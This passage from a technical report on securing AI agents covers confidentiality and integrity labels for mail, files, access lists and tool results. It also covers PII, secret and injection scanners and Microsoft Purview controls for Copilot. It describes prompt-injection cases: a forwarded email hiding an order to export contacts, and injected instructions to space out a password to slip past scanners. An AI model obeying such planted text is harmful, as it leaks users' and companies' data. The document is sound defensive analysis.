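The markers are ordinary GitHub issue labels, such as "triaged," that a maintainer adds by hand. With another setting, a maintainer's thumbs-up counts as an approval, and a thumbs-down overrides that approval.

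As documented, an approval applies to the item, not to a version of its text, so the person who opened an issue can edit it after a maintainer has read and approved it, and the marker stays in place. GitHub Next mentions a related weakness, which is that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can post comments that the guard will grade as approved.

Filtering is also incomplete in the preparatory steps that run before the agent starts. These steps can fetch GitHub data, which GitHub filters by the minimum grade but not yet by the block list or the markers. Text from a blocked collaborator could therefore reach a preparatory step, and perhaps the agent if the step saves the text to a file that the agent opens.

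### Recipients as a reader set, and senders as a sign of trust

The natural reader set for an email is the sender plus everyone on the "To" and "Cc" lines, because telling people what they already have discloses nothing new. Priya's message therefore got the label {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's got {Alex, Marco}. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls the confidentiality rule for sinks *permitted flow*.

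The program has to expand group addresses into their individual members. If Priya writes to the sales team's address and the program treats that address as a single reader, it will stop the agent from replying to a member of the team. If it expands the address using the current membership, it will include people who joined after the message was sent and may never have seen it.

A message's recipient list is a good guide to who has seen it, but a label based on that list often excludes people who could safely see the message. Suppose Priya, in an office of 50 people, tells only Alex the date of the summer party. The label excludes the other 48, none of whom needs excluding. If she sends Alex the sales preview instead, the label excludes the same 48, and perhaps 40 of them should not see the figures early. Counted by pairs of message and excluded person, precision is 0 for the first message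 and 40/48, or 83 percent, for the second. Public newsletters are another common case. If one is addressed to Alex, the agent may not mention its contents to anybody else in the office.

Coverage is better, because mail usually goes to people who are allowed to read it. The exception is a message sent to the wrong people. If Priya accidentally sends the preview to the whole company and asks everyone to delete it, the label still allows Marco to read it, and the agent can repeat the figures to him the next day.

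An email's recipients don't determine its integrity label, so the obvious choice is to base that label on the sender. Anyone can type a false address into the "From" line, so the program first needs evidence that the message is genuine. Mail servers can supply this by authenticating the sending domain. The program could then label authenticated mail from colleagues as trusted and all other mail as untrusted.

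A genuine sender can pass on hostile text. Suppose a customer emails Priya and hides an instruction at the bottom of the message telling any AI agent to export the contact list. Priya forwards it to Alex with the note "Can you look into this?" Her address is authentic, so the sender rule labels the whole message trusted. But the message also contains the customer's text, so it should be labeled untrusted.

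The mistake would disable both of the basic protections in Microsoft's Teams policy, which allows a message from a trusted context without checking who will read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues more generally that authentication establishes where data came from but must not automatically confer trust, because it does not show that the data is safe or correct. The paper treats proof of origin only as a reason to relax a particular policy. For example, a company might let an authenticated message from its booking system move a meeting but still prevent that message from causing the agent to send a file.

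A stricter sender rule would trust a colleague's message only if it contained no forwarded text, quotation or attachment. That would catch Priya's forward but not a paragraph she had copied and pasted. A developer who wants a guarantee has to treat all mail as untrusted, which means the agent cannot take consequential actions after reading even a colleague's ordinary request.

### Path rules, copies and file versions

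OpenParallax, a project that builds controls for agents, documents a typical set of path rules. Each rule tests a file's name or path and assigns one of five levels, from public to critical. The program tries the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first match. A shortened version of its sample policy has three rules:

1. If the name contains "patient," "diagnosis," "prescription" or "medical," the file is restricted.
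2. If the name is `.env`, `.env.local` or `.env.production`, which usually hold passwords, the file is critical.
3. Any other file is public.

The order matters when a file matches more than one rule. Suppose a developer adds a rule between the second and third that labels files ending in `.key` "critical" because they contain encryption keys. The file `patient-portal.key` matches the first rule, so it gets "restricted," the lower of the two levels, and the program never reaches the new rule. If the catch-all rule were at the top, every file would be public.

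A developer can put the strictest rules first. The program could instead test every rule and take the join of the matches, so that order would no longer matter. The developer would then have to write exceptions into the rules. OpenParallax supports such exceptions, so a rule for password files can exclude harmless templates such as `.env.example`.

File names also don't reliably identify sensitive files. In one of OpenParallax's examples, the program restricts `nda-acme-2024.pdf`, a non-disclosure agreement, because its name contains "nda." Those letters also appear in "agenda," "calendar" and "standard." Under a plain substring rule, the agent could not email a meeting agenda, while a copy of the agreement saved as `acme-signed.pdf` would match nothing and count as public. Requiring a separator after "nda" would remove most of those false blocks, but the renamed agreement would still count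 as public.

A path rule labels a file by its location, so the label does not follow text that moves. If somebody saves a personnel file in the folder for press releases, the rule labels it public. If Alex copies two paragraphs from `patient-intake-2024.pdf` into `notes.txt`, those paragraphs lose their restriction. A program can transfer the label when the agent makes a copy through its tools, but it has no record of what Alex copies in an ordinary text editor.

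A file can also have several paths, for instance when a shortcut in one folder points to a document in another. The program has to find the real location before it applies the rules, or the agent could get a more permissive label for the document by opening it through the shortcut. *Agent libOS* converts file and repository names to a standard form before it authorises an operation.

*Agent libOS* also deals with files that change after someone labels them. A path refers to whatever the file currently contains, so the design ties labels to immutable references, each of which identifies one version of a file or stored object. Data that the agent derives from several files carries references to all the versions it came from, along with their combined label.

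An approval is more precise when it names the version of the file it covers. Suppose the agent wants to send a summary of version 3 of a sales forecast to an accountant whose clearance means a person must approve the release. Alex approves, and the program records a release for this summary, this recipient and version 3 of the file. Before the agent sends the summary, Priya adds a table of salaries, which creates version 4. If the agent rewrites the summary to include the salaries, the release no longer matches, and the program has to request approval again. The release can be used only once and does not change the label on the forecast. GitHub's approval markers would be safer if they were also tied to the text the maintainer read.

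The version number does not show whether the original label was right. If the forecast was in the wrong folder from the start, the program will attach the wrong label to version 3.

### Access lists that are too broad or out of date

A document store already records who can open each file, and a program can turn that record into a reader set. The program has to combine the permissions on the file and its parent folders with group memberships and any sharing links. The resulting set is more exact than a path rule, and nobody has to guess what a name in the path means.

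But the list records who can open a file, which is often a much larger group than those who should know its contents. Suppose a personnel manager saves a salary review in a folder that the whole company can open, and hardly anyone knows it is there. When Marco asks Alex's agent how the company decides pay rises, the agent searches the folder, finds the review and quotes it. The check passes because Marco is in the reader set. He could already open the file, but he probably would never have found it without the agent.

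Microsoft intends these checks to involve the user when an action may reveal information to someone who did not previously have access. The check met that aim even though it let the salary review reach Marco, because the file's permissions already gave him access. Correcting those permissions would also correct the label. Otherwise, the program needs an additional restriction from another source, such as the sensitivity label that Microsoft Purview stores with a document.

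An access list can also change between when the agent reads a file and when it acts. At 9:00 the agent reads the forecast, which Alex, Priya and Marco can open. At 9:30 Priya removes Marco from the list. At 10:00 the agent drafts a reply to Marco. The program will allow the reply if it uses a list saved at 9:00, but refuse it if it looks up the list again at 10:00. If Priya had instead added Marco at 9:30, the saved list would have blocked a harmless reply.

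GitHub's MCP server is designed for the later lookup, which is usually better but can grant too much access when the text has changed along with the permissions. If Priya deletes a paragraph at 9:30 and then gives Marco access, he can open the file at 10:00 but can't see the deleted paragraph, which is still in the agent's context. To catch this, the program would have to record which version the agent read and check whether Marco could ever have opened that version.

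### One result from several sources

All these bindings assume that data has one origin, but a single tool call often returns data from many. A mailbox search may return 30 messages with 30 different sets of recipients. The simplest safe label for the result is the join of all 30 messages' labels, which may leave only Alex as a permitted reader.

When a search covers several repositories, GitHub's server labels the whole result private if any repository in it is private. In a result with 19 issues from public repositories and one from a private repository, the label restricts all 20 issues although only one needs it, a precision of 5 percent. An empty result counts as public because it contains no repository data, although it reveals that nothing matched the search. According to pkg.go.dev, a later version of the code extends the rule to gists (short pieces of shared text), so one secret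 gist makes the whole list private.

Microsoft's gateway can label individual fields in tool calls and results, which travel as JSON, a text format that nests named fields inside one another. The gateway attaches a separate list of labels and uses JSONPath, a standard notation for locations in JSON, to identify each label's field. `$` means the whole structure, and `$.messages[0].body` means the body of the first message.

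For Alex's mailbox, the list could contain two reader sets:

- `$.messages[0]`: {Alex, Priya}
- `$.messages[1]`: {Alex, Marco}

Not every field needs an explicit label, because a field without one can take its label from the object that contains it or from its own contents. The subject and body of the first message take that message's label, {Alex, Priya}. The list `$.messages` takes its label from its contents, and the usual join gives {Alex}. A program that passes only the first message to the agent can therefore use the label {Alex, Priya} and permit a reply to Priya.

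A container takes on the labels of its contents only if it has no label of its own. In Microsoft's example of a call that sends a message to a Teams channel, the call as a whole is labeled untrusted and public, while the message text is labeled trusted and readable by only two people. A policy that checked confidentiality only for the whole call would treat the message as public. The sample policy avoids this by checking the readers of the text field itself, and anyone who writes a new policy has to check individual fields too.

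Field labels help only while the fields stay separate. If the program puts the full search result into the main model's context, the context's label becomes the join of all the labels in it, and the finer labels no longer make a difference. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists how finely to divide a model's context as an unsolved problem and suggests starting with existing boundaries, such as those between messages or between the user's text and a tool's. To benefit from finer labels, a program has to keep some fields out of the main model's context, for instance by giving them to a quarantined model.

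### The work of writing bindings, and attempts to automate it

Somebody has to write these rules and keep them up to date. Microsoft's gateway needs separate preparation for each tool, so a company with 10 servers of 20 tools each would have to do that work 200 times. Kravchenko and colleagues ask for a similar amount of detail in APPA, where a tool's contract states the label its result is expected to contribute, the tool's effects when it succeeds, and the conditions for calling it.

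*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that manual labelling takes a lot of work and can produce inconsistent labels. It proposes to move the work to MCP server developers by replacing the protocol's optional hints with required labels, including one for whether data is sensitive. A developer would label each tool once, and every client could use those labels, but clients would have to trust them. The paper considers that trust reasonable for a company's in-house tools, and suggests certification or a list of trusted vendors for tools from an open market.

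A language model can also write the first draft of the labels. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which checks agents' tool calls against fixed labels on tools. Each tool has five attributes. Three describe whether it works on local, external or physical things, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how much harm it could cause. The other two label its results as personal or general, and as trusted or "unfiltered," which corresponds to untrusted.

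To test automatic labelling, Ji and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the descriptions, inputs and outputs of 80 tools from InjecAgent, a set of prompt-injection tests. Human annotators labelled the same tools independently. The comparison uses Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of tools on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions. A κ of 1 means complete agreement. κ was 0.95 overall and lowest, at 0.77, for the potential for harm. In one case the model rated a tool that opens web pages as low-risk, while the humans rated it as moderate because the tool could lead a user to a phishing site.

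Ji and colleagues also publish the individual labels, for 79 tools. If the human labels are correct, a count of the two attributes that concern results gives these figures:

| Label that restricts the result | Coverage | Precision | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 41 of 42 (98%) | 41 of 45 (91%) | 0.87 |
| Unfiltered | 45 of 45 (100%) | 45 of 48 (94%) | 0.92 |

In seven of the eight errors, the model's label was too strict. The instructions to be cautious about calling anything trusted probably contributed to this. In the other error, the label was too permissive. The model labelled the results of a tool that updates a Facebook profile as general, while the humans labelled them as personal.

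These figures describe labels on tools, and the coverage and precision of labels on the data itself may be very different. The tool that reads Gmail is labelled personal and unfiltered for every message, whether it returns a medical report or a newsletter. Both the model and the humans labelled the results of GitHub's repository search as general, although an agent with the right login can use it to find private repositories. Even perfect agreement between the model and the humans would not reveal that error. The personal category covers sensitive personal information, so it excludes a company's secret source code. A fixed label on the tool also cannot distinguish between repositories, which GitHub's own server does.

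One label can also cause false blocks later in a task. In a test with 52 tools and harmless tasks, SEAgent wrongly stopped two tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled unfiltered, before recording health data or booking an appointment. These were about 5 percent of the tasks that used three or more tools, and no simpler tasks were wrongly blocked. Ji and colleagues suggest that a real deployment could label Wikipedia as trusted. This would remove the false blocks, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then plant instructions that the policy would not stop.

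SEAgent blocked every attack in its two prompt-injection benchmarks, but those tests used labels that humans had checked, so they do not show how many attacks would succeed with the model's uncorrected labels. Ji and colleagues recommend that tool developers label their own tools where possible, and that people review any labels a model produces.

A tool's description may be incomplete or wrong, but a program can look for better evidence in the software itself. IBM Research outlines a method that infers labels for MCP-based agents in three steps. It first analyses the source code and libraries to find out what the agent can do and how it handles data. It then adds information from the deployment's configuration. Finally, it runs the agent and monitors its network traffic and files to check the inferred labels. For a mailbox tool, the code might show a call to a mail service, the configuration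 might name the account, and the traffic would show which servers the tool contacts. IBM says combining the steps makes the labels more accurate, but its summary gives no figures.

Observing a tool during a test could show that the server's author wrongly described it as reaching nothing external. However, the test would miss any behavior it doesn't trigger. For example, a tool that contacts an outside file host only for large attachments will look self-contained until somebody tests it with one.

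## Scanning content, and combining it with the other rules

Content scanning assigns labels by examining the data itself. When Alex copies two paragraphs from a patient's file into `notes.txt`, a path rule no longer tracks them, but a scanner may still detect the patient's number. Scanning can also find sensitive text in a folder marked public, or suggest that a file from an unlabelled tool is harmless. But the same fact can get a different label if it is phrased differently.

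Most scanners report a category, such as "bank account number," so the program needs a rule that turns the category into a label. The text of a salary review shows that the review is about salaries but not whether Priya may read it. A company can assign a reader set to each category, such as the personnel department for salaries, and the program can join that set with the one from the source.

### Patterns, checksums and nearby keywords

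The simplest scanners search for text in a fixed format. For payment cards, such a scanner can work in three steps:

1. A pattern finds every run of 13 to 19 digits, with or without spaces.
2. A checksum removes numbers that cannot be valid. Cards use the Luhn checksum: starting from the right, double every second digit, subtract 9 from any result above 9, and add everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111 the total is 30, so the number passes.
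3. A keyword test looks for words such as "card" or "payment" near the number.

About one random number in ten passes the checksum, so the keywords still matter. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, a Cisco study (Hsu and Berlin, 2026), gives the example "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111." The number passes the first two steps, but the words before it show that it is an order number, not a card number.

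A checksum can also discard numbers that need protection. If Alex mistypes one digit of his card number, the number fails the checksum, although most of it is still exposed. Hsu and Berlin's detector therefore flags any number that the text presents as a card number and leaves the checksum to later software.

Keywords involve a similar trade-off. Hsu and Berlin relabelled a set of synthetic texts in eight languages and looked at five kinds of identifier, including passport and card numbers. A word that names the identifier, such as "passport," appeared in only 54 percent of the texts labelled as containing one both before and after the relabelling, so a scanner that required such a word would miss the other 46 percent. If the scanner also accepted looser words, such as "ID," it could find up to 80 percent. But those words also appeared in 27.5 percent of the texts that lost the label, many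 of which contained a number with nothing to show what it was.

Patterns are most accurate when the format is distinctive. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports that rules on a Russian benchmark had F1 scores of 100 percent for email addresses, 95.5 percent for bank cards and 88 percent for a tax number. F1 combines precision *P* and coverage *C* as 2*PC*/(*P* + *C*).

Dates and ordinary numbers are harder to classify. Presidio, an open-source detector originally developed by Microsoft, combines patterns with a model that recognises names. *SurrogateShield* (2026) found that Presidio's precision on birth dates was 51 percent, because its date rule matches every date. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) measured 25 percent precision and 75 percent coverage on transcripts of maths tutoring, where ordinary numbers can look like identifiers.

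Scanners for passwords and access keys also vary widely. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested two common ones on GitHub issue reports. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 known credentials in live web applications, and the last three rows show some of its results.

| Scanner | Test set | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruffleHog | Issue reports | 55% | 94% |
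| Gitleaks | Issue reports | 49% | 90% |
| SecretSifter | Web applications | 86% | 78% |
| Titus | Web applications | 78% | 21% |
| JSluice | Web applications | 41% | 32% |

Small details of a pattern can cause these misses. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) changed only the character after a credential. Of 16 characters that commonly follow a credential, eight caused Gitleaks to reject it. Another scanner in the study recognised Amazon access keys only when the matching secret key was also present. An agent may read the two keys in separate tool results, so a scanner that examines one result at a time could miss the access key.

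### Exact matching against known records

A company can avoid most chance matches by searching for its actual records instead of a general format. It exports a list of, say, customers' account numbers and removes spaces and hyphens. It stores a keyed hash of each number, which is a scrambled value that a program can compare but that does not reveal the number to anyone without the key. When text arrives, the scanner finds possible account numbers, hashes them the same way and looks for them among the stored hashes.

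Precision depends on how rare the values are. If a company has 20,000 employees with six-digit staff numbers, about 2 percent of all six-digit numbers belong to an employee, and many invoice numbers will match. The scanner can reduce these errors by also requiring the surname from the same record to appear nearby.

Coverage depends on the list. If it includes 9,000 of a company's 10,000 customers, a scan can find at most 90 percent of the account numbers, and coverage falls as new customers join unless somebody updates the list. For documents, the company can store hashes of overlapping runs of words. A scan can then find a paragraph that Alex pasted into an email, but not a summary he wrote in his own words.

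### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples how surrounding words affect the meaning of a number or name. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI made from a small language model. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates the probability that each token belongs to each of eight categories, such as private phone numbers or secrets, or to none. A decoder then chooses the most likely consistent sequence of categories, so that the tokens of a phone number form one item. Developers can adjust the decoder to favour precision or coverage.

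This model's results depend heavily on the test set. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) reports an independent test of the model on 32 datasets.

| Test set | Tested by | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic personal data (PII-Masking-300k) | de Bourcy and colleagues | 94% | 98% |
| Credentials in code (CredData) | de Bourcy and colleagues | 75% | 96.5% |
| Synthetic medical and legal questions (SPY) | de Bourcy and colleagues | 41% | 79.5% |
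| Synthetic personal data (AI4Privacy) | Uppala | 86% | 85% |
| Customer support, English (Kiji) | Uppala | 46% | 84% |
| Financial text, English (Gretel) | Uppala | 64% | 49% |
| Medical questions only (SPY) | Uppala | 32% | 82% |

Part of the spread in results comes from the counting rules. De Bourcy and colleagues count tokens in these tests, while Uppala counts a detection only if it starts and ends at the right characters. Uppala's rule is too strict for labelling, because a program can restrict a whole message even if the scanner finds only part of an address. In the SPY dataset, only facts about the author count as personal, so correctly detecting somebody else's name also counts as a false positive.

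Training the classifier further on local data can remove much of the problem. When de Bourcy and colleagues did this with 1 percent of SPY's training examples, precision rose to 89 percent and coverage to 87 percent. With 10 percent of the examples, both reached 96 percent. A company would need its own labelled messages to do the same, and its messages are less uniform than SPY's synthetic data.

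The classifier also relies heavily on clues in the surrounding text. De Bourcy and colleagues measured 86 percent coverage in simple English sentences when the clue came just before the item, as in "my home landline number." Coverage fell to 70.5 percent when the clue came afterwards and to 58 percent with no clue. For phone numbers alone, it fell from 92 to 32 percent. A spreadsheet cell that an agent reads without its column heading lacks this kind of clue, so the tool should return the heading too.

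Measured coverage also depends on how the test texts are labeled. Hsu and Berlin tested their detector and three others at the same false-positive rate, at most 0.1 percent for each category on 100,000 real chatbot conversations. On the synthetic texts in eight languages, their detector found 92 percent of the texts with social security numbers under their own labels and 24 percent under the dataset's original labels, although its output was the same. Two language models that reviewed samples of the disputed texts agreed with the new labels in about 70 percent of cases, so neither 92 nor 24 percent is a neutral measure of how many numbers the detector missed.

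Many credential scanners combine patterns with a classifier. IssueGuard uses 761 patterns to find candidates, and a small language model then classifies each one as a real secret or a placeholder based on the 200 characters around it. On issue reports, precision was 92.5 percent and coverage was 93 percent. On text from 178 real repositories, coverage was 87 percent but precision was 51 percent. The examples in the first test were selected using the same patterns, so the 93 percent coverage figure doesn't account for secrets that none of the patterns match.

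The proportion of real secrets in a test also affects a scanner's score. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 of 98.5 percent, but half of its 3,000 candidates were real secrets, so a scanner that flagged every candidate would have a precision of 50 percent.

### Language models that follow a written policy

A language model can classify text using instructions that an administrator writes in ordinary language. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026, from Amazon and OpenAI) describes a scanner of this kind, built for requests to coding agents. A program intercepts each request and sends it to a separate model along with a 106-line policy. The policy defines eight categories, specifies when to allow a request, block it or ask for review, and gives 12 examples. The model returns a decision and the categories that apply. If it fails to answer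 within 10 seconds or returns something unreadable, the program blocks the request.

Park and colleagues tested it on 927 synthetic requests. It stopped 355 of the 368 sensitive requests (96.5 percent) and wrongly stopped 17 of the other 559 (3 percent), which gives a precision of 95 percent. But 40 percent of the test requests were sensitive. If only 1 percent were, the same error rates would give a precision of about 24 percent.

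Much of the result depended on the policy text. With a one-line instruction instead, the same model stopped only 60 percent of the sensitive requests. The result also depended on the model. With the full policy, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped 86 percent, Ministral 8B stopped 90 percent and Llama 3.1 8B stopped 64 percent. Park and colleagues report that the policy achieves 86 to 96.5 percent across four models, but that range leaves out the Llama result.

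*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of scanner on the same 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. For the most sensitive categories, which include health, religion and dates of birth, coverage was 7 percent for Presidio, 57 percent for OpenAI's Privacy Filter, and 74 and 77 percent for the language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap between Presidio and the language models was wider for partial mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of a number. Presidio found 2 percent of those, and the two language models found 78 and 84 percent.

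People also find sensitivity hard to judge. When Vats and colleagues had people check how sensitive each item was, agreement was 90.5 percent, but Cohen's κ was only 0.25. The comparison between "most sensitive" and "less sensitive" data is therefore less certain than the comparison between scanners.

If an outside company hosts the language model that classifies files, scanning a confidential file sends it to that company before it has a label. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company's gateway to outside models. The gateway avoids this problem by running both its patterns and its trained detector in-house.

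### Sensitive content that scanners miss

Suppose Priya writes, "We'll beat last autumn by about a fifth." The sentence reveals the quarterly sales, but pattern matching misses it because it contains no account number, name or confidentiality marking. An exact match with the sales spreadsheet fails because the sentence contains none of its figures, and a classifier trained on personal identifiers has no category for it. A language model might recognise it if the policy mentions unreleased sales, but it also needs information about whether the company has published them, because the sentence is harmless after publication.

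Four of the 13 sensitive requests that PolicyGuard missed contained this kind of unmarked business information. Two others contained partial details that were sensitive only in combination. PolicyGuard also judges each request separately, so it can miss information that an earlier message made sensitive. A scanner that sees the whole conversation could catch some of these cases, but it may miss more of them when the related passages are far apart. De Bourcy and colleagues tested texts in which a user first says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later. Their classifier missed more of the numbers as the gap grew.

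Images and encrypted files may have no text for the scanner to examine. A program can first extract text from an image of a contract, but extraction errors can remove a keyword or stop a pattern from matching. It cannot read an encrypted attachment without the key. The program should record files it cannot read as unscanned. If it treats them the same as files in which it found no sensitive text, encrypting a file will make it look harmless.

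### Scanning for injected instructions

Scanners can also look for instructions that an outsider has planted in a message. This concerns integrity, and it is harder than recognizing Priya's sales figures, which she makes no attempt to disguise, because an attacker can try different wordings until one gets past the scanner.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluated detectors on two agent benchmarks. Four kept false positives near zero and caught more than half of the injections on each benchmark, and two of those caught more than 70 percent. The attacks did not adapt to the detector, so the paper treats its detection rates as upper bounds. If each message independently has a 30 percent chance of passing, an attacker who sends five differently worded messages has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one through.

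Some developers report much better figures. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) mentions a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent and an accuracy of 98.5 percent, but notes that the training and test examples came from the same distribution, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on unfamiliar messages.

A clean scan is therefore poor evidence that a stranger's email deserves the trusted label. The mail service Mails.ai gives each incoming message a score from 0 to 1, and its help page *Prompt-injection scanning on every inbound* warns developers never to treat a low score "as a green light." The page recommends holding every message that scores 0.5 or more for human review. If the scanner cannot run, the message gets a score of 0.5, so it is held too.

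If the program already labels all outside mail untrusted, an injection scanner cannot make that label any stricter, but it can still remove an obvious attack before the model reads it. The scanner is more useful for labeling messages from trusted sources. If it detects the hidden instruction in the customer's email that Priya forwarded, it can change the message's label from trusted to untrusted.

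Attackers can also evade a scan for sensitive data if it happens only at the sink. They could inject an instruction to put spaces between the characters of a password before sending it. In de Bourcy and colleagues' tests, unusual spacing reduced coverage to 63 percent, and spelling out digits as words reduced it to 67 percent. Scanning the password when the agent first reads it avoids this problem, because the label then follows everything the agent derives from the password.

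### Whether a scanner may remove restrictions

A scanner can have one of two powers over a label that comes from a source binding or a default rule. An add-only scanner can make the label more restrictive but never less. If *B* is the existing label and *S* is the label that the scanner suggests, the result is

*B* ⊔ *S*.

If the scanner finds nothing, *S* is trusted and public, and the join leaves *B* unchanged. A faulty scanner can cause needless blocks, but it cannot release anything that the other rules would have restricted.

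A release-capable scanner can also replace a restrictive label with a more permissive one. If it finds nothing sensitive in a file that is private only by default, it labels the file public. This can prevent many needless blocks, but it also makes public any sensitive file the scanner misses.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the add-only approach for groups of agents that work together. A language model helps attach labels, and its explanations can serve as evidence but cannot clear a label. Fixed rules release an action only if the task requires it and its target is authorised. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the model's labels can vary, so the rules are deterministic only once those labels are set.

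If a scanner can release files, its judgments must be right for the guarantee to hold. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, a policy language for agents, list scanners' judgments among the parts their system has to trust. They also point out that changing a label does not remove secret content. A scanner that releases a file changes the label but leaves all the text in place. In their main example, by contrast, a function copies only approved fields from a private report and labels the copy public, while the original stays confidential.

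A company can limit this power to data whose label is only a default, or set a ceiling on what the scanner may return, as APPA does. For the payments company's gateway, *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes scanning as a way to reduce exposure that complements the company's classification of its data but does not replace it.

### An invented example with 1,000 items

Suppose that an agent can read 1,000 items, of which 100 are sensitive. All the figures in this example are invented. Source bindings cover 600 of the items, and the other 400 have no binding:

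| Source | Items | Sensitive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound private | 150 | 70 | 80 |
| Bound public | 450 | 5 | 445 |
| Unbound | 400 | 25 | 375 |

The scanner catches 80 percent of the sensitive items in every group and wrongly flags 4 percent of the harmless ones. The company could combine it with the bindings in several ways:

| Rule | Restricted | Of which sensitive | Precision | Coverage |
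|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict everything | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| Bindings with a private default | 550 | 95 | 17% | 95% |
| Bindings with a private default; scanner may release unbound items | 185 | 90 | 49% | 90% |
| Bindings with a private default; scanner may restrict public-bound items | 572 | 99 | 17% | 99% |
| Bindings with a private default; scanner may do both | 207 | 94 | 45% | 94% |
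| Scanner alone | 116 | 80 | 69% | 80% |

With bindings and a private default, the program restricts the 150 private-bound items and the 400 unbound ones. Coverage drops from 100 to 95 percent because five sensitive items are in sources that somebody marked public. Precision stays low mainly because of the default, which restricts 375 harmless items to protect 25 sensitive ones.

Letting the scanner release unbound items removes most of the unnecessary restrictions. The scanner flags 20 of the 25 sensitive unbound items and 15 of the 375 harmless ones, and these 35 stay restricted. The other 365 become public, of which 360 are harmless and five are sensitive. Including the private-bound items, the program now restricts 185 items, of which 90 are sensitive.

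Using the scanner only to restrict public-bound items raises coverage to 99 percent, because it catches four of the five sensitive items among them. It also wrongly restricts about 18 harmless items, so only about 18 percent of the new restrictions are correct. This share is low despite the scanner's 4 percent false-positive rate because sensitive items are rare in public sources. It is close to the existing precision of 17 percent, so overall precision hardly changes.

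The scanner alone has the highest precision, but it misses 20 sensitive items, 14 of them in private-bound sources, where a binding would have protected them. A company that let its scanner override every binding would get the same result as using the scanner alone, however carefully it had written the bindings.

The choice of default also affects what happens when the scanner fails. A public default with an add-only scanner on the unbound items would restrict the same 185 items as a private default with a release-capable scanner. But if the scanner crashes or cannot read an encrypted file, the private default keeps the item restricted until a scan clears it, while the public default leaves it open until a scan flags it.

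These results assume that the scanner works equally well everywhere. But the unbound items might be mostly unmarked business text, of which the scanner catches only 40 percent. If the scanner is allowed to release those items, coverage falls from 90 to 80 percent, but precision falls only from 49 to 46 percent, so a developer watching precision would barely notice. With an add-only scanner, coverage would be 97 percent if it caught just 40 percent of the sensitive public-bound items, and 95 percent if it caught none, because the bindings and the default provide that much without it.

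To find out what a release-capable scanner lets through, somebody has to read items it released. In the original example, five of the 365 released items are sensitive. A random sample of 100 has about a 20 percent chance of containing none of them, so a reviewer could conclude that the scanner made no mistakes.

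## Sensitivity labels in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's files and mail to answer employees' questions, and drafts documents in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. Companies control it through Microsoft Purview, a set of tools that protect sensitive data using stored labels, a rule about who sent an email, and content scanning. Most of these controls decide what Copilot may read, whereas designs that keep a context label let the model read first, then check where the result may go.

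### What a Purview label contains

A sensitivity label is a category, such as "Confidential," that a company defines and attaches to a file or email. The label can also enforce protection settings such as encryption, which Microsoft says stay with the content. Unlike a path rule's label, a sensitivity label therefore remains when the file moves to another folder, but it does not automatically carry over to text that Alex pastes into a plain text file.

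In Microsoft's documentation, the example company Contoso uses five labels: Highly Confidential, Confidential, Internal, Public and Personal. An administrator gives each label a priority number, usually higher for more sensitive content, so the labels form ordered levels. A label that encrypts a file also specifies who may open the file and what they may do with it, which makes the label more like a reader set.

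Purview labels don't record whether content comes from a trusted source (its integrity). An email labelled "Internal" may still contain text written by a stranger, so Microsoft needs a separate rule for the risk from untrusted text.

Alex can choose a label from a menu in Word. His company can also set a default label for new documents, or write an automatic policy that applies a label when a scan finds, for example, passport numbers. A rule that checks only the label's name treats labels from all three sources alike, so a wrong label applied by an automatic policy has the same effect on Copilot as a wrong label chosen by Alex.

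### Why a label alone need not stop Copilot

Copilot works with the permissions of the person using it, so it cannot answer from a file that the user cannot open. If the user can open the file, Copilot's access depends on the usage rights the file's label grants and on whether a data loss prevention (DLP) rule blocks Copilot from using files with that label. Naming a label "Highly Confidential" does not block Copilot by itself.

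Usage rights apply when the label encrypts the file. The VIEW right lets somebody read the file, and the EXTRACT right lets them copy content out of it. Copilot may return the file's data only if the user has both. If a company gives Alex VIEW but not EXTRACT for a contract, he can read it, but he cannot copy passages from it and Copilot cannot summarise it for him.

To write a DLP rule for Copilot, an administrator selects "Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat" as the place where the policy applies, lists the labels to look for as the condition, and chooses the action that prevents Copilot from processing the content. According to Microsoft, Copilot may still cite a matching item, but it doesn't open the item or use its content. The citation can still reveal sensitive information through the file name, as with `closure-of-leeds-office.docx`.

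The same label can therefore have quite different effects. If Alex has permission to open a file labelled "Highly Confidential" that the rule can reach, the possibilities are:

| Encryption set by the label | DLP rule for the label | What Copilot does for Alex |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Uses the content |
| None | Yes | May cite the file but does not use its content |
| Alex has VIEW only | No | Cannot return the content |
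| Alex has VIEW and EXTRACT | No | Uses the content |
| Alex has VIEW and EXTRACT | Yes | May cite the file but does not use its content |

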